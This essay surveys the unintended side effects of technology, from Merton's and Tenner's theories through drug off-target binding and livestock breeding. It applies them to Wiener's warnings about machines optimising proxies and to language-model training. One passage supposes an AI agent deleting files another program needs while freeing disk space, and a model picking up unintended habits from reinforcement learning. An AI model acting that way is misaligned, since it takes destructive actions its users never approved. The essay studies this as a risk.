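# Unexpected side effects of new technologies, and what they imply for the predictability of AI

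## What the claim says and where it comes from

The target of a technology is the effect its makers were trying to produce, and its side effects are everything else it does, good or bad. Engineers, historians and sociologists have collected examples of side effects for most of a century. The general claim they draw from these examples is that new technologies have side effects and multiply into variants (versions that differ from the original in design, behavior or use), and that both are hard to foresee.

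Early refrigerators kept food from spoiling, but their doors latched shut. Children playing hide-and-seek suffocated inside abandoned ones, and engineers switched to push doors only after a media outcry, according to USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology*.

Facebook and Twitter offered people a free way to spread opinions without gatekeepers. In *A World of Unintended Consequences*, the historian of technology Edward Tenner (2025) recounts how the same services became a way to target advertisements at likely buyers.

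Many thinkers predicted that crowds organizing by phone and social media would topple one authoritarian regime after another. Tenner remarks that the people who stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 imagined they were toppling such a regime. The forecasters foresaw what the technology could do but not who would use it, and forecasts about technology often fail this way.

### Merton's five sources

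The sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* was the first systematic treatment of the subject. He defined purposive action as conduct that involves a motive and therefore a choice between alternatives, even if the purpose is unclear or the person is irrational. Merton was most interested in formally organized action, because an organization usually writes down its aims and methods, and an observer can then compare the outcome with the plan. He warned that this comparison can mislead, because people sometimes claim afterwards that they intended whatever happened. Most technologies are products of formally organized action.

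Merton then identified five reasons people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. Econlib, an online economics library, describes the first two, ignorance and error, as the most pervasive.

Ignorance is the simplest case, in which people lack the knowledge they need to forecast correctly. Inventors are especially prone to it because many inventions work before anyone understands why. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* links this directly to unexpected consequences. Even understanding the device may not be enough. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024), quotes a study of a hospital that tried to reduce medical error by introducing a computerized system for entering doctors' orders. Patient mortality rose significantly because the system did not work in practice as people had expected. Merton added that some ignorance is a reasonable choice,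 since finding things out takes time and effort that people need for other purposes.

Error means misjudging relevant facts that are within reach. For Merton, its usual form is habit, where people assume that an action will work again because it worked before, and overlook that the circumstances have changed. For example, the engineer Henry Petroski argued that bridge designers grow more confident with each success and build on a larger scale until something fails. One of his cases was the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940 when wind set it vibrating.

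Merton called the third source the "imperious immediacy of interest". Someone wants the immediate result so badly that they don't consider other results, even when information about them is available. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, the excursion ship *Eastland* received extra lifeboats and a stiffened deck. The economist George W. Hilton showed in 1995 that these additions made the ship top-heavy, which led it to capsize in the Chicago River.

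People acting on basic values, by contrast, follow a principle and consider the consequences irrelevant. Merton took his example from Max Weber's history of Protestantism. Believers worked hard and spent little because their faith demanded it, but this made them rich, and their wealth made them less austere.

The last case is the self-defeating prediction, a forecast that changes the behavior it describes. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer under capitalism. Merton suggested that socialist preaching of this prediction helped workers organize, which slowed the process. Warnings about technology can also defeat themselves. If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks mistaken, which makes it harder to judge how accurate past forecasts were.

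Better research would help with ignorance and some errors. It would have done little to prevent the *Eastland* disaster, because any naval architect who took the time could have done the calculation.

### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

Merton's title contains the word "unanticipated". In his later and more famous book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he used "unintended" as though it meant the same thing, and most social scientists followed him. The two words describe different failures. An effect is unintended if nobody was aiming at it, and unanticipated if nobody saw it coming. Whatever people intend they also anticipate, at least as a hope, so three combinations are possible:

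| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | The target | (impossible) |
| Unintended | Drowsiness from a painkiller | Deaths in latched refrigerators |

Andrews gives the example of a painkiller. A doctor who prescribes it does not want to make the patient drowsy, but knows it will, and advises the patient not to drive. Most side effects on a drug's label are likewise foreseen but not intended.

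Using "unintended" to mean "unforeseen" is misleading because it suggests that nobody could have known about the harm, which leaves only the question of how to know more next time. If somebody did know, the question is why they went ahead and whether the benefit justified it. Daniel Ellsberg made this argument about the Vietnam War in 1972. He found that military and civilian specialists had told presidents in detail what to expect, although most Americans believed those presidents had stumbled into a quagmire one small step at a time. In *Unintended Consequences*, Parvin and Pollock make the same criticism of technology designers, who can use the phrase to disclaim responsibility for perfectly predictable harms.

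According to Andrews, people who study the future professionally try to turn unanticipated effects into anticipated ones. An anticipated effect of this kind is still unintended and may still do harm. A company that releases a chatbot knowing that it sometimes invents facts is in the doctor's position, with the same duty to weigh the harm and warn the user.

### Tenner and the question of how many

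Merton promised a book on the subject but never wrote it. The nearest thing to one is Edward Tenner's *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), which consists mostly of cases and has little formal theory. Tenner's central idea is the "revenge effect", which *The Gremlin in the Machine*, a review of the book in the Wilson Quarterly, defines as an unforeseen consequence that creates a new problem or undoes the solution to an old one. The term is narrower than "side effect" because it excludes pleasant surprises and known drawbacks. The idea grew out of an earlier essay on how computers had multiplied office paper instead of abolishing it. Tenner also cites the 1956 collision of two liners, the *Stockholm* and the *Andrea Doria*, which safety experts called "radar-assisted".

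Tenner added two observations that Merton's list lacks. The first is that technology tends to replace acute problems with subtler ones, without ever quite eliminating the acute ones. The second, which *Things Do Indeed Bite Back* quotes from Tenner's book, is that "the real benefits usually are not the ones that we expected", and that the same is true of the perils.

In 2025 Tenner went further and wrote that unintended consequences "tend to outnumber intended ones". The essay supports this with cases and a similar remark by the management writer Tom Peters. The claim may be true, but nobody has counted the consequences, and it is hard to see how anyone would. The refrigerator latch, for example, could count as one consequence or as one for each death. An inventor usually has one or two goals, and an observer can divide the other effects as finely as they like, so counting this way almost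 guarantees that the unintended consequences outnumber the intended ones.

The research literature does not help much in assessing the general claim. Gripenberg, Sveiby and Segercrantz (2012), in *Challenging the Innovation Paradigm*, searched a large database for articles with "innovation" in the title that studied undesirable consequences. They found 26, about one in a thousand, a share that they say had not changed since the 1960s. This count reflects what researchers find interesting more than what technologies do. But with so few studies, the evidence for the claim consists mostly of cases that somebody found memorable, which tend to be disasters.

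Tenner does not think that everything backfires. Some risk analysts have argued that seat belts and antilock brakes are futile because drivers respond by taking more risks. According to Harvard Magazine's *Essays from Edward Tenner*, he looked at the accident statistics and concluded that this is wrong as a general long-term rule, though it may hold while a device is new. He also thinks that chance events have as much potential for good surprises as for bad ones. The Sydney Opera House, for example, ran 1,300% over budget but became Australia's unofficial emblem.

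### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied the claim to AI as early as December 1959, in a lecture in Chicago. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener argued against the common opinion that only what someone has put into a machine can come out of it.

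His evidence was a program that played checkers. IBM had developed it, and it worked roughly as follows. For each move it could make, the program measured certain features of the resulting position, such as the pieces won or lost and how freely the remaining ones could move. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results:

score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The program then played the move with the highest score. In the simplest programs of this type, the weights stay fixed. The learning version stopped from time to time, went through its record of past games, and worked out which weights corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. The program had set the final weights itself, using features people had chosen, and its tactics could be quite unforeseen.

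The program also had a weakness. It used the same strategy throughout the game, and a strategy suited to a crowded board worked poorly when only a few pieces remained and the program had to maneuver them into position. Researchers would now call this a failure of generalization, meaning that a trained system performs poorly on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Wiener worried about what would happen once people used such machines for more than games. Nobody can train a machine for nuclear war on a record of real nuclear wars, so the trainers would have to use war games. If the scoring rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should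 have stopped production six months earlier. The number of bottles is what people in the field now call a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants.

The speed of machines makes this worse. Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but that may be too late if the machine has already acted. He wrote that if people cannot step in once the machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

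Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage preserved in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel was surely right that a machine is not a genie, but Wiener's argument does not require it to have a will. It requires only subsidiary intentions that the programmer failed to work out in advance, and Samuel's own program had produced some of those. His reply is also weaker for present-day systems, because their programmers specify a learning procedure that produces most of the rules for behavior.

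People still make broader versions of the argument. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that every new technology, including AI, brings a period in which society cannot yet handle its harmful uses, because destructive applications are easier to find than constructive ones. Others, such as the researcher Katja Grace, have doubts about the AI version.

### How a language model is made

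Most of the AI systems in the news are language models, programs that read and write text. A language model is essentially a formula with adjustable weights, like the checkers program, but it has billions of weights or more, and no programmer has picked out the features. Training adjusts the weights, usually in stages, to improve a score called the training objective.

The first is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous amount of text. Anthropic, for instance, trained its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on public information from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every "token", which may be a piece of a word). The training program compares this with the word that actually came next and computes a penalty:

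loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the better direction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts text well. To do so, it has had to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal about how people behave, none of which anyone entered by hand.

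A pretrained model continues text, which isn't always helpful. It might follow a question with five more questions, as an exam would. So developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. These are typically conversations in which the assistant behaves as the developer would like. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining and changes only the text.

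In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task and learns from their scores instead of copying example text. For a programming problem, the score may come from an automatic test of whether the code runs correctly; for a conversation, it may come from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. If three attempts out of ten pass the test, everything the model did in those three becomes somewhat more likely, including any habit that had nothing to do with passing.

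These later stages matter more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, although using more computing power for initial training still helps. Variants are also easy to make. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, and Anthropic turned one into the other by adding safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

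### Side effects of training and side effects of acting

An AI system can have side effects in two quite different senses, and Wiener's examples happen to include one of each.

A side effect of training is a disposition that the model acquires without anyone intending it. For example, the checkers program's makers wanted it to win, but the process that made it good in the middle of the game left it with a strategy that worked badly at the end. Such dispositions need not be sinister. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 expresses more of a preference for creative and narrative tasks than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, did. Presumably nobody set that as a goal.

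A side effect of acting is something the system disturbs in the world while carrying out a task. In Wiener's bottle factory story, for example, the machine does what its owner asked, and the damage comes from what the instruction left out. This could happen even if the machine had not picked up any strange habits. Likewise, an AI agent told to free up disk space might delete files that another program needs, because nobody mentioned them.

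The two problems need different remedies. A bad disposition stays with the model across tasks, so the developer has to find it and change the training. Specifying the task better or limiting what the system can access may be enough to prevent damage from a poorly specified task. In practice, the two causes can be hard to separate. If a model was rewarded in training for finishing quickly, it may have learned not to check what else it is about to delete, in which case the missing files result from both the instruction and the training.

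## Why changing one property changes others: drugs and animal breeding

Reinforcement learning can give a model habits that nobody intended. Chemists and animal breeders have a similar problem, and they have been measuring it for much longer. A chemist who wants one property has to choose a whole molecule, and a breeder has to choose a whole animal, so they also get all the other properties of what they chose.

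### How a drug reaches the wrong protein

Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a protein. Proteins are long folded chains with pockets in their surface. A molecule with the right shape and electric charges can fit into a pocket and block the protein or switch it on. To develop such a drug, chemists typically pick a protein that contributes to a disease, test many molecules against it, and modify the most promising ones until they bind tightly.

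Then a patient swallows the drug, and the blood carries it past thousands of other proteins. Some of these have similar pockets, often because they share an evolutionary origin with the intended protein. For example, humans have more than 500 protein kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on and off by attaching a phosphate group to them. Kinases take the phosphate from a small molecule called ATP, so nearly all of them have a pocket that fits ATP. A drug that blocks one kinase by occupying this pocket often fits the pockets of several others. When a drug acts on molecules other than the one it was designed for, pharmacologists call the results off-target effects.

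Even a perfectly selective drug could have side effects, because the body uses the same protein for different jobs. Older antihistamines relieve hay fever by blocking a histamine receptor in the nose. The same receptor in the brain helps keep people awake, so the drugs make them drowsy. Chemists reduced this problem by finding antihistamines that mostly stay out of the brain. A drug that merely fit the receptor better would still have blocked it there.

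### How many proteins, and how many side effects

Pharmacologists call every protein that a drug acts on a "target", even if the drug wasn't designed to act on it. According to *How Reliable Are Ligand-Centric Methods for Target Fishing?*, which covers 745 approved drugs, the mean number of known targets per drug is eight and the median is three, counting only proteins that the drug affects at a concentration of 10 micromolar or less. The cancer drug sunitinib, a kinase inhibitor, has 262. With a stricter limit of 1 micromolar, sunitinib still has 192, while the HIV drug nelfinavir has only one, the viral enzyme that it is meant to block.

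*Drug repurposing improves disease targeting 11-fold* made a separate count and found the same median of three proteins per drug, with a range from 1 to 251. Six of the ten substances with the most proteins were natural ones such as copper, which many enzymes need to work. So a long list of proteins does not always mean that a drug is poorly targeted.

The average number of proteins a drug is known to bind depends heavily on which data people use. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* recounts that Mestres and colleagues got 1.8 proteins per drug from a database of accepted therapeutic targets, 2.7 from a database of measured binding strengths, and 6.3 when they considered both kinds of evidence. All of these figures are probably too low, because nobody has tested most drugs against most proteins, and a blank in a database usually means that nobody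 tested that pair. Drug Target Review's *From fragments to maps* adds that public data rarely include tests in which a drug did not bind.

EvE Bio, a research organization in North Carolina, is trying to collect the missing data. Its *The Pharmome Map* describes testing 1,397 drugs, most of them approved in the United States, against three large classes of human proteins under the same conditions. According to Convergent Research's *EvE Bio*, the people behind the project believe that no drug acts only on its intended protein. They also think that developers check their drugs against only a handful of proteins already associated with harmful side effects. They have an interest in saying so, and nelfinavir may be a counterexample to the first claim, although a drug with one known target could easily have others that nobody has tested.

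Drugs have more side effects than known targets. Kuhn, Letunic and colleagues built SIDER, the best-known database of side effects, by running a program over the package inserts of medicines (*The SIDER database of drugs and side effects*, 2015). The program looked for words from a medical dictionary and discarded those that referred to the illness being treated. It found 140,064 pairings of a drug with a side effect across 1,430 drugs, or about 98 per drug.

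Some of these side effects may not be caused by the drugs. People who take a placebo also get headaches, and only 10,790 of the pairs, about 8%, came with a frequency under placebo for comparison. As with the deaths in latched refrigerators, the count also depends partly on how finely the observer divides side effects. The first version of SIDER listed 1,450 different side effects and had about 70 per drug. The second, three years later, listed 4,192 and had about 100 per drug, though medicines had not become that much more harmful.

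Researchers have not since settled on a better number. *OnSIDES database* (Belloni, 2025) reports more than 3.6 million pairs of a drug and a side effect, which a language model extracted from 47,211 drug labels. This is about 76 pairs per label, and the total is so large mainly because many labels describe the same drug. According to a notice on SIDER's website, its data are out of date, and the European Bioinformatics Institute planned to start work on a database with a similar aim in 2026.

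Earlier work that Kuhn and colleagues cite gives better evidence than these totals that many side effects come from drugs binding to proteins. In that work, researchers used side effects to predict which proteins a drug binds. They could do this because two drugs that cause the same unusual set of symptoms often act on the same protein, even if chemists designed them for different ones.

### A toy calculation, and what is wrong with it

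Suppose that a drug meets 500 proteins besides the intended one, and that it has a 1% chance of binding each of them, independently of the others. Then:

expected number of off-target bindings = 500 × 0.01 = 5

chance of no off-target binding = 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

So a molecule with a 99% chance of avoiding each protein has less than a 1% chance of avoiding them all. To have a 50% chance of making a drug that binds to none of them, the chemist would need to reduce the chance of binding to about 0.14% per protein. This is the basic reason to expect side effects from anything that interacts with a large number of other things, even when nobody has been careless.

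The measurements contradict the assumption of independence. If it held, most drugs would bind close to the average number of proteins, the median would be about the same as the average, and fewer than one in 10,000 drugs would bind more than 15 of the 500 proteins. In reality the average is eight, the median is three, and sunitinib binds 262.

One reason is that proteins come in families, so a drug that binds one kinase is much more likely to bind other kinases. *Quantifying the Tendency of Therapeutic Target Proteins* explains that molecules also differ in how readily they stick to proteins in general, and that proteins differ in how many molecules they bind. Some of the skew comes from testing. Companies routinely try kinase inhibitors on large panels of kinases, so they find more off-target binding than they would for a drug they tested on ten proteins.

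This greatly affects the chance that a drug is clean. Suppose instead that nine out of ten molecules have a 0.2% chance of binding each protein, and the tenth has an 8.2% chance. The average is still five off-target bindings per drug (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41). But the chance that a drug has no off-target bindings is now about 33%, because over a third of the selective molecules have none. The simple calculation can therefore get the average right but underestimate the share of clean drugs by a factor of about 50.

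A drug's accidental bindings tend to cluster among relatives of the intended protein. This mostly helps chemists, because they can test those relatives first. If the bindings were scattered at random, chemists would have to test every protein to find them.

Off-target binding also doesn't always cause harm. A drug may never reach a high enough concentration in the body to affect a protein it binds weakly, and some off-target binding is useful. *High-resolution view of compound promiscuity* notes that cancer treatment relies heavily on kinase inhibitors that act on many proteins, while for infections and chronic inflammation, developers try hard to make drugs that act on only one.

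### The breeder's formula

Animal breeders have a general formula for how much changing one trait of their animals will change another, but chemists have no such formula for the properties of a molecule.

Chickens differ in body weight, partly because of genes and partly because of feed, housing, disease and luck. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences among the animals. For growth rate in meat chickens it is roughly 40%. Genetic correlation measures how strongly the genetic effects on two traits are related, on a scale from −1 to 1. If it is negative, the genes that raise one trait tend to lower the other.

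Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, describe two causes of genetic correlation between two traits. In pleiotropy, a single gene affects both traits. In linkage, two genes sit so close on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit them together. We would expect pleiotropy in a trait like growth, because growth depends on many chemical processes that the body also uses for other purposes.

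When a breeder selects for trait X, the resulting change in trait Y is called the correlated response. Per generation, it is:

CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_g · σ_Y

Here i is the intensity of selection, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average for X. The two h terms are the square roots of the heritabilities, r_g is the genetic correlation, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y.

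Take a breeder who keeps the fastest-growing fifth of a flock as parents, which makes i about 1.4. Let Y be a health score with a standard deviation of 10 points, and let h_X = 0.6, h_Y = 0.5 and r_g = −0.4. Then:

CR = 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.4) × 10 = −1.68

The average health score falls by 1.68 points per generation, which would be easy to miss in a flock where birds commonly differ by 10 points. After ten generations, if the parameters stay the same, it has fallen by about 17 points, and the average bird is less healthy than about 95% of the original flock. Growth improves by about half a standard deviation per generation. This comes from replacing Y with X in the formula, which gives 1.4 × 0.36 because the genetic correlation of a trait with itself is 1. Measured in standard deviations, the decline in health is a third as large as the gain in growth.

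The breeder might also look at the flock beforehand and conclude that there was no problem. What people can observe directly is the overall correlation between two traits, which mixes the genetic correlation with an environmental one, r_e:

r_p = h_X · h_Y · r_g + e_X · e_Y · r_e, where e = √(1 − h²)

Good feed and clean housing make birds both bigger and healthier. Suppose that r_e is 0.3. With the numbers from the example, the genetic part of the correlation is −0.12 and the environmental part is about +0.21, which add up to +0.09. Faster-growing birds would then be slightly healthier than the rest, but breeding from them would make the flock less healthy.

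Estimates of genetic correlations are usually imprecise and can differ between populations. The correlations also change over time, because selection changes how common each gene variant is. The formula therefore predicts the next few generations reasonably well but the distant future poorly. It also can't predict changes in traits that nobody has measured.

### What happened to farm animals

Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 references on chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle bred for high production. Meat chickens had changed most, growing about 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 in 1996. Genetic selection accounted for 85 to 90% of the increase in body weight.

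Some of that growth came from overeating, which no breeder would have asked for. In one long experiment, researchers bred one line of chickens for high weight and another for low weight. They then damaged the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that signals when an animal has eaten enough. Hens from the low-weight line became obese, as expected, but the damage had no such effect on the high-weight hens, which suggests that their sense of fullness was already impaired. When force-fed on their first day of life, low-weight chicks could take in 150% more than they ate voluntarily, but high-weight chicks were already eating all they could hold. The high-weight birds were also fatter.

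The review contains many comparisons between selected animals and others. These are among the larger differences:

| Animals compared | Problem | Selected for production | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial chickens of 1991 and a line dating from 1957 | Deaths by 42 days of age | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| The same | Abnormal cartilage in the shinbone | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Chickens bred for high and for low weight | Defective eggs | 17.1% | 2.4% |
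| Turkeys bred for weight and unselected turkeys | Deaths in an outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Boars bred for lean growth and unselected boars | Weak hind legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| Cows bred for milk and average cows | Days from calving to next pregnancy | 217 | 74 |

The turkey and boar results are more convincing than the others because each had an unselected control group. The commercial chickens of 1991 did not descend from the 1957 line, so the two may have differed from the start. Comparing a high-weight line with a low-weight line doesn't show which of them changed. The figures for cows come from only 20 animals, and a larger experiment found no significant difference in how the same measure changed over the years.

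For dairy cattle in general, the evidence was mixed. Nearly all the estimates that Rauw and colleagues collected linked genes for higher milk yield to more mastitis, an infection of the udder. But the same genes were also linked to slightly fewer ovarian cysts. Farm records are hard to interpret because farmers treat their best cows differently. For example, they give these cows more chances to become pregnant before sending them to slaughter.

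Records can also hide a side effect. A study of pigs on two farms at first found no clear link between lean growth and long gaps between litters when it included only sows that went on to have another litter. The researchers then added the sows that the farms had slaughtered after weaning, assuming that these had failed to come back into heat, and found a consistent link.

The review explains the general pattern with resource allocation theory. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, and whatever goes into muscle or milk cannot also go into fighting an infection. Traits left out of the breeding goal are the most likely to suffer. This would explain why high-yielding Western dairy breeds do poorly in the tropics, where heat and disease make extra demands and feed is scarcer. Limited supply may also explain the heart failure that became common in fast-growing chickens, which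 need more oxygen but have smaller hearts and lungs in proportion to their bodies.

Because its authors were looking for undesirable effects, the review cannot show what proportion of side effects are bad, and they think there are probably good ones too. Studies of behavior suggest that the direction of a side effect is hard to guess. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* reports that selection for more eggs has produced more aggressive hens in some studies, while hens that convert feed efficiently were less aggressive in another. Breeding pigs for lean growth favored fearful ones that were prone to a dangerous stress reaction and whose meat was often pale and watery, even though calm farm animals tend to gain weight faster than excitable ones.

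Later work supports the broad conclusion. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) found that breeders had focused on growth and so neglected fertility, health and welfare. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* describes a meta-analysis by Van der Most and colleagues, which found that selecting poultry for fast growth had a large negative effect on immune function.

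Production has kept rising despite these side effects, and *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* treats this as a puzzle. Part of the explanation is that farmers work around the side effects. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens when mating, so the industry switched entirely to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight. A breeder who tracked only weight would have seen steady improvement and missed the problem.

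### Belyaev's foxes

The most famous correlated response is in foxes. In the 1950s the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms and bred the ones that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into the cage. In the usual telling, he had friendly foxes within ten generations, and they also had floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, although he had selected only for tameness.

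Many domesticated animals have some of these traits, and biologists call the set the domestication syndrome. A popular explanation involves neural crest cells, which appear early in an embryo and go on to form pigment cells, parts of the face, and the glands that produce adrenaline. If selection for calmness works by weakening these cells, it could also change an animal's coat and skull, which would be an example of pleiotropy affecting many traits.

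*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes to eastern Canada, where the Soviet fur farms had bought their stock. Farmers there had been breeding foxes in captivity since the 1880s and had deliberately selected for white markings. Photographs from the period show foxes that let people hold them, and some had floppy ears. Many of the traits that supposedly emerged in Siberia were therefore already present in the Canadian foxes.

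The physical changes were also less common than the story implies. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Late-rising ears, which explain the floppy-eared foxes in the photographs, occurred in 0.23% and 0.17%. Because both populations descended from few animals, chance alone could have produced even the larger differences. If the genes for tameness were responsible, the tamest foxes should also be the most likely to have white patches, and nobody has shown this. In rats bred for tameness, researchers found no association between the genes for white spotting and the genes for tameness.

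Other biologists have defended the syndrome. According to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023), Zeder replied that evidence of the syndrome in the founding foxes cannot be evidence against it. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues argued that the criteria of Lord and colleagues were so strict that they excluded changes nearly all domesticated animals share. *The domestication of the larynx* cites a repeat of the experiment with wild-caught rats, in which selection for tameness again changed other traits. Those changes were in behavior, physiology and brain chemistry, which are all closely related to fear, so they are less surprising than a change in the ears.

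Gleeson and Wilson accept that the syndrome exists but doubt that it has a single genetic cause. They think that domestication changed the conditions of reproduction in similar ways for many species, and that this led those species to develop similar traits. For example, males no longer had to compete for mates in the same way, and food and predators affected reproduction differently.

The objections seem strong enough that the foxes should not be the main example of a correlated response. The turkeys are a better example because researchers compared selected birds with an unselected control and found large differences. The foxes do illustrate an effect that the breeder's formula omits. Breeding from a few animals can change traits by chance, even traits unconnected to the selected one.

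Many traits also stay the same. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for low fear of humans, the birds became calmer and explored less. Their motivation to perch and dust-bathe did not change, according to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*. Selecting for one trait has little effect on another if the genetic correlation between them is close to zero.

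### Muir's hens

Sometimes the side effect falls on other animals. A hen in a crowded cage affects how many eggs her cage-mates lay, for instance by pecking them or keeping them from the feed. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that geneticists separate a hen's direct effect on her own production from her "associative" effect on the production of others. If a breeder ranks hens by their own eggs, the harm that a hen does appears only in her neighbors' records. In a cage of nine, for example, one hen might lay ten more eggs than average but reduce the output of each of the other eight by two. She would look like the best hen in the cage, even though the cage as a whole would produce six fewer eggs because of her. A breeder who selects hens like her will fill the next generation's cages with similar hens.

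Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, selected whole groups instead. Starting in 1982, he housed each family of hens (the daughters of one father) together in a cage and kept or rejected the family according to how the whole group did. The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Most of the improvement had come by the third generation.

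The number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year. Much of the increase came from hens living longer, as average survival rose from 169 to 348 days. At the original laying rate, the extra days would have raised the total to about 181 eggs. The rest came from the laying rate, which rose from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred days. Egg weight did not change.

Muir kept the unselected hens in single cages, so the comparison does not show how they would have fared in groups by the sixth generation. Better management over the years might explain some of the improvement, but it seems unlikely to explain a drop from 68% to 8.8%. Beak trimming is a common way to limit injuries from pecking, but these birds had intact beaks, and Muir concluded that selection might have made trimming unnecessary. So whether selection made the hens' behavior worse or better depended on whether the score included the harm.

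### What it costs to remove a side effect

Breeders can do the same for any trait that they are able to measure and that varies genetically, but they pay for it in slower progress toward the target. Take the flock whose health score fell by 1.68 points per generation. To keep the score steady, the breeder can rank birds on growth and health together. With both traits in standard deviations, and a weight w on health, the change in health is proportional to:

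−0.12 + 0.25w

The first number is the genetic drag from selecting for growth (h_X · h_Y · r_g), and 0.25 is the heritability of health. The sum is zero when w is 0.48. If the breeder ranks the birds this way and again keeps the best fifth, health stays constant, but growth improves by about 0.37 standard deviations per generation instead of 0.50, which is about a quarter less.

New Zealand sheep breeders who selected for resistance to facial eczema, a disease that sheep get from a fungus in pasture, could not select as hard for productive traits as other breeders could, according to Farmers Weekly. When only so many lambs can become parents, a breeder who rejects some for poor resistance has to accept others that grow less well.

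In 1998, Rauw and colleagues recommended broader breeding goals and warned that breeders would have to accept slower gains in production. They also considered changing the environment, with richer feed or germ-free housing, but this is expensive and can leave the animals dependent on those conditions. Broader goals are also limited, because breeders have to know about a side effect before they can select against it.

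Dairy breeders took the advice or reached the same conclusion independently. While they were selecting mainly for milk, cows had become less fertile and the time between calves had grown longer. When the problem became clear around 2000, breeders shifted much of their selection from milk to health and fertility, according to the Dutch agricultural knowledge platform Groen Kennisnet, and breeders of other farm animals did the same. From about 2010 they could estimate an animal's genetic merit from its DNA, which made it easier to improve several traits at once. But Rauw and colleagues had estimated that a new breeding goal could take five to ten years to change commercial herds, so farmers presumably kept milking less fertile cows for years after breeders changed their goals.

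## What happens after release: new uses, new versions and adaptation

A drug binds to the same proteins however many people take it, so a thorough enough laboratory could in principle find its off-target effects before it went on sale. Other side effects arise only once people start using a technology. Users find purposes its makers never considered, other developers build their own versions, people change their habits in response, and bacteria adapt too.

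### Uses nobody planned

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that inventors rarely foresee the main uses of an invention, even once they know it works. Guglielmo Marconi thought of radio as a way to send private messages where nobody could run a wire, such as to ships. A future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for public broadcasts, the Sunday sermon. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to communications. By the early 1990s, fiber-optic cables could carry nearly 1.5 million conversations on laser light, compared with 138 on the best transatlantic cable of 1966.

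The effects of new technologies are hard to predict partly because the technologies start out crude. The first electronic digital computer, ENIAC, filled a huge room and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes. People who thought the world needed only a few computers were roughly right about the machines they knew, but they did not foresee how much computers would improve. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences rejected gas turbines for aircraft because it expected them to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

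A technology's main use may also depend on a second invention. Telephone companies could not use lasers without glass fibers to carry the light, and the fibers of the early 1960s were not good enough.

Inventors usually work on a narrow problem. British engineers built the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people thought of it only as a pump. In 1956, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing, although the British catering company Lyons had been doing its accounts on a computer since 1951.

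Rosenberg thinks "ignorance" describes this situation better than "uncertainty", because nobody has even a rough idea of the probabilities. That makes it a case of Merton's first cause.

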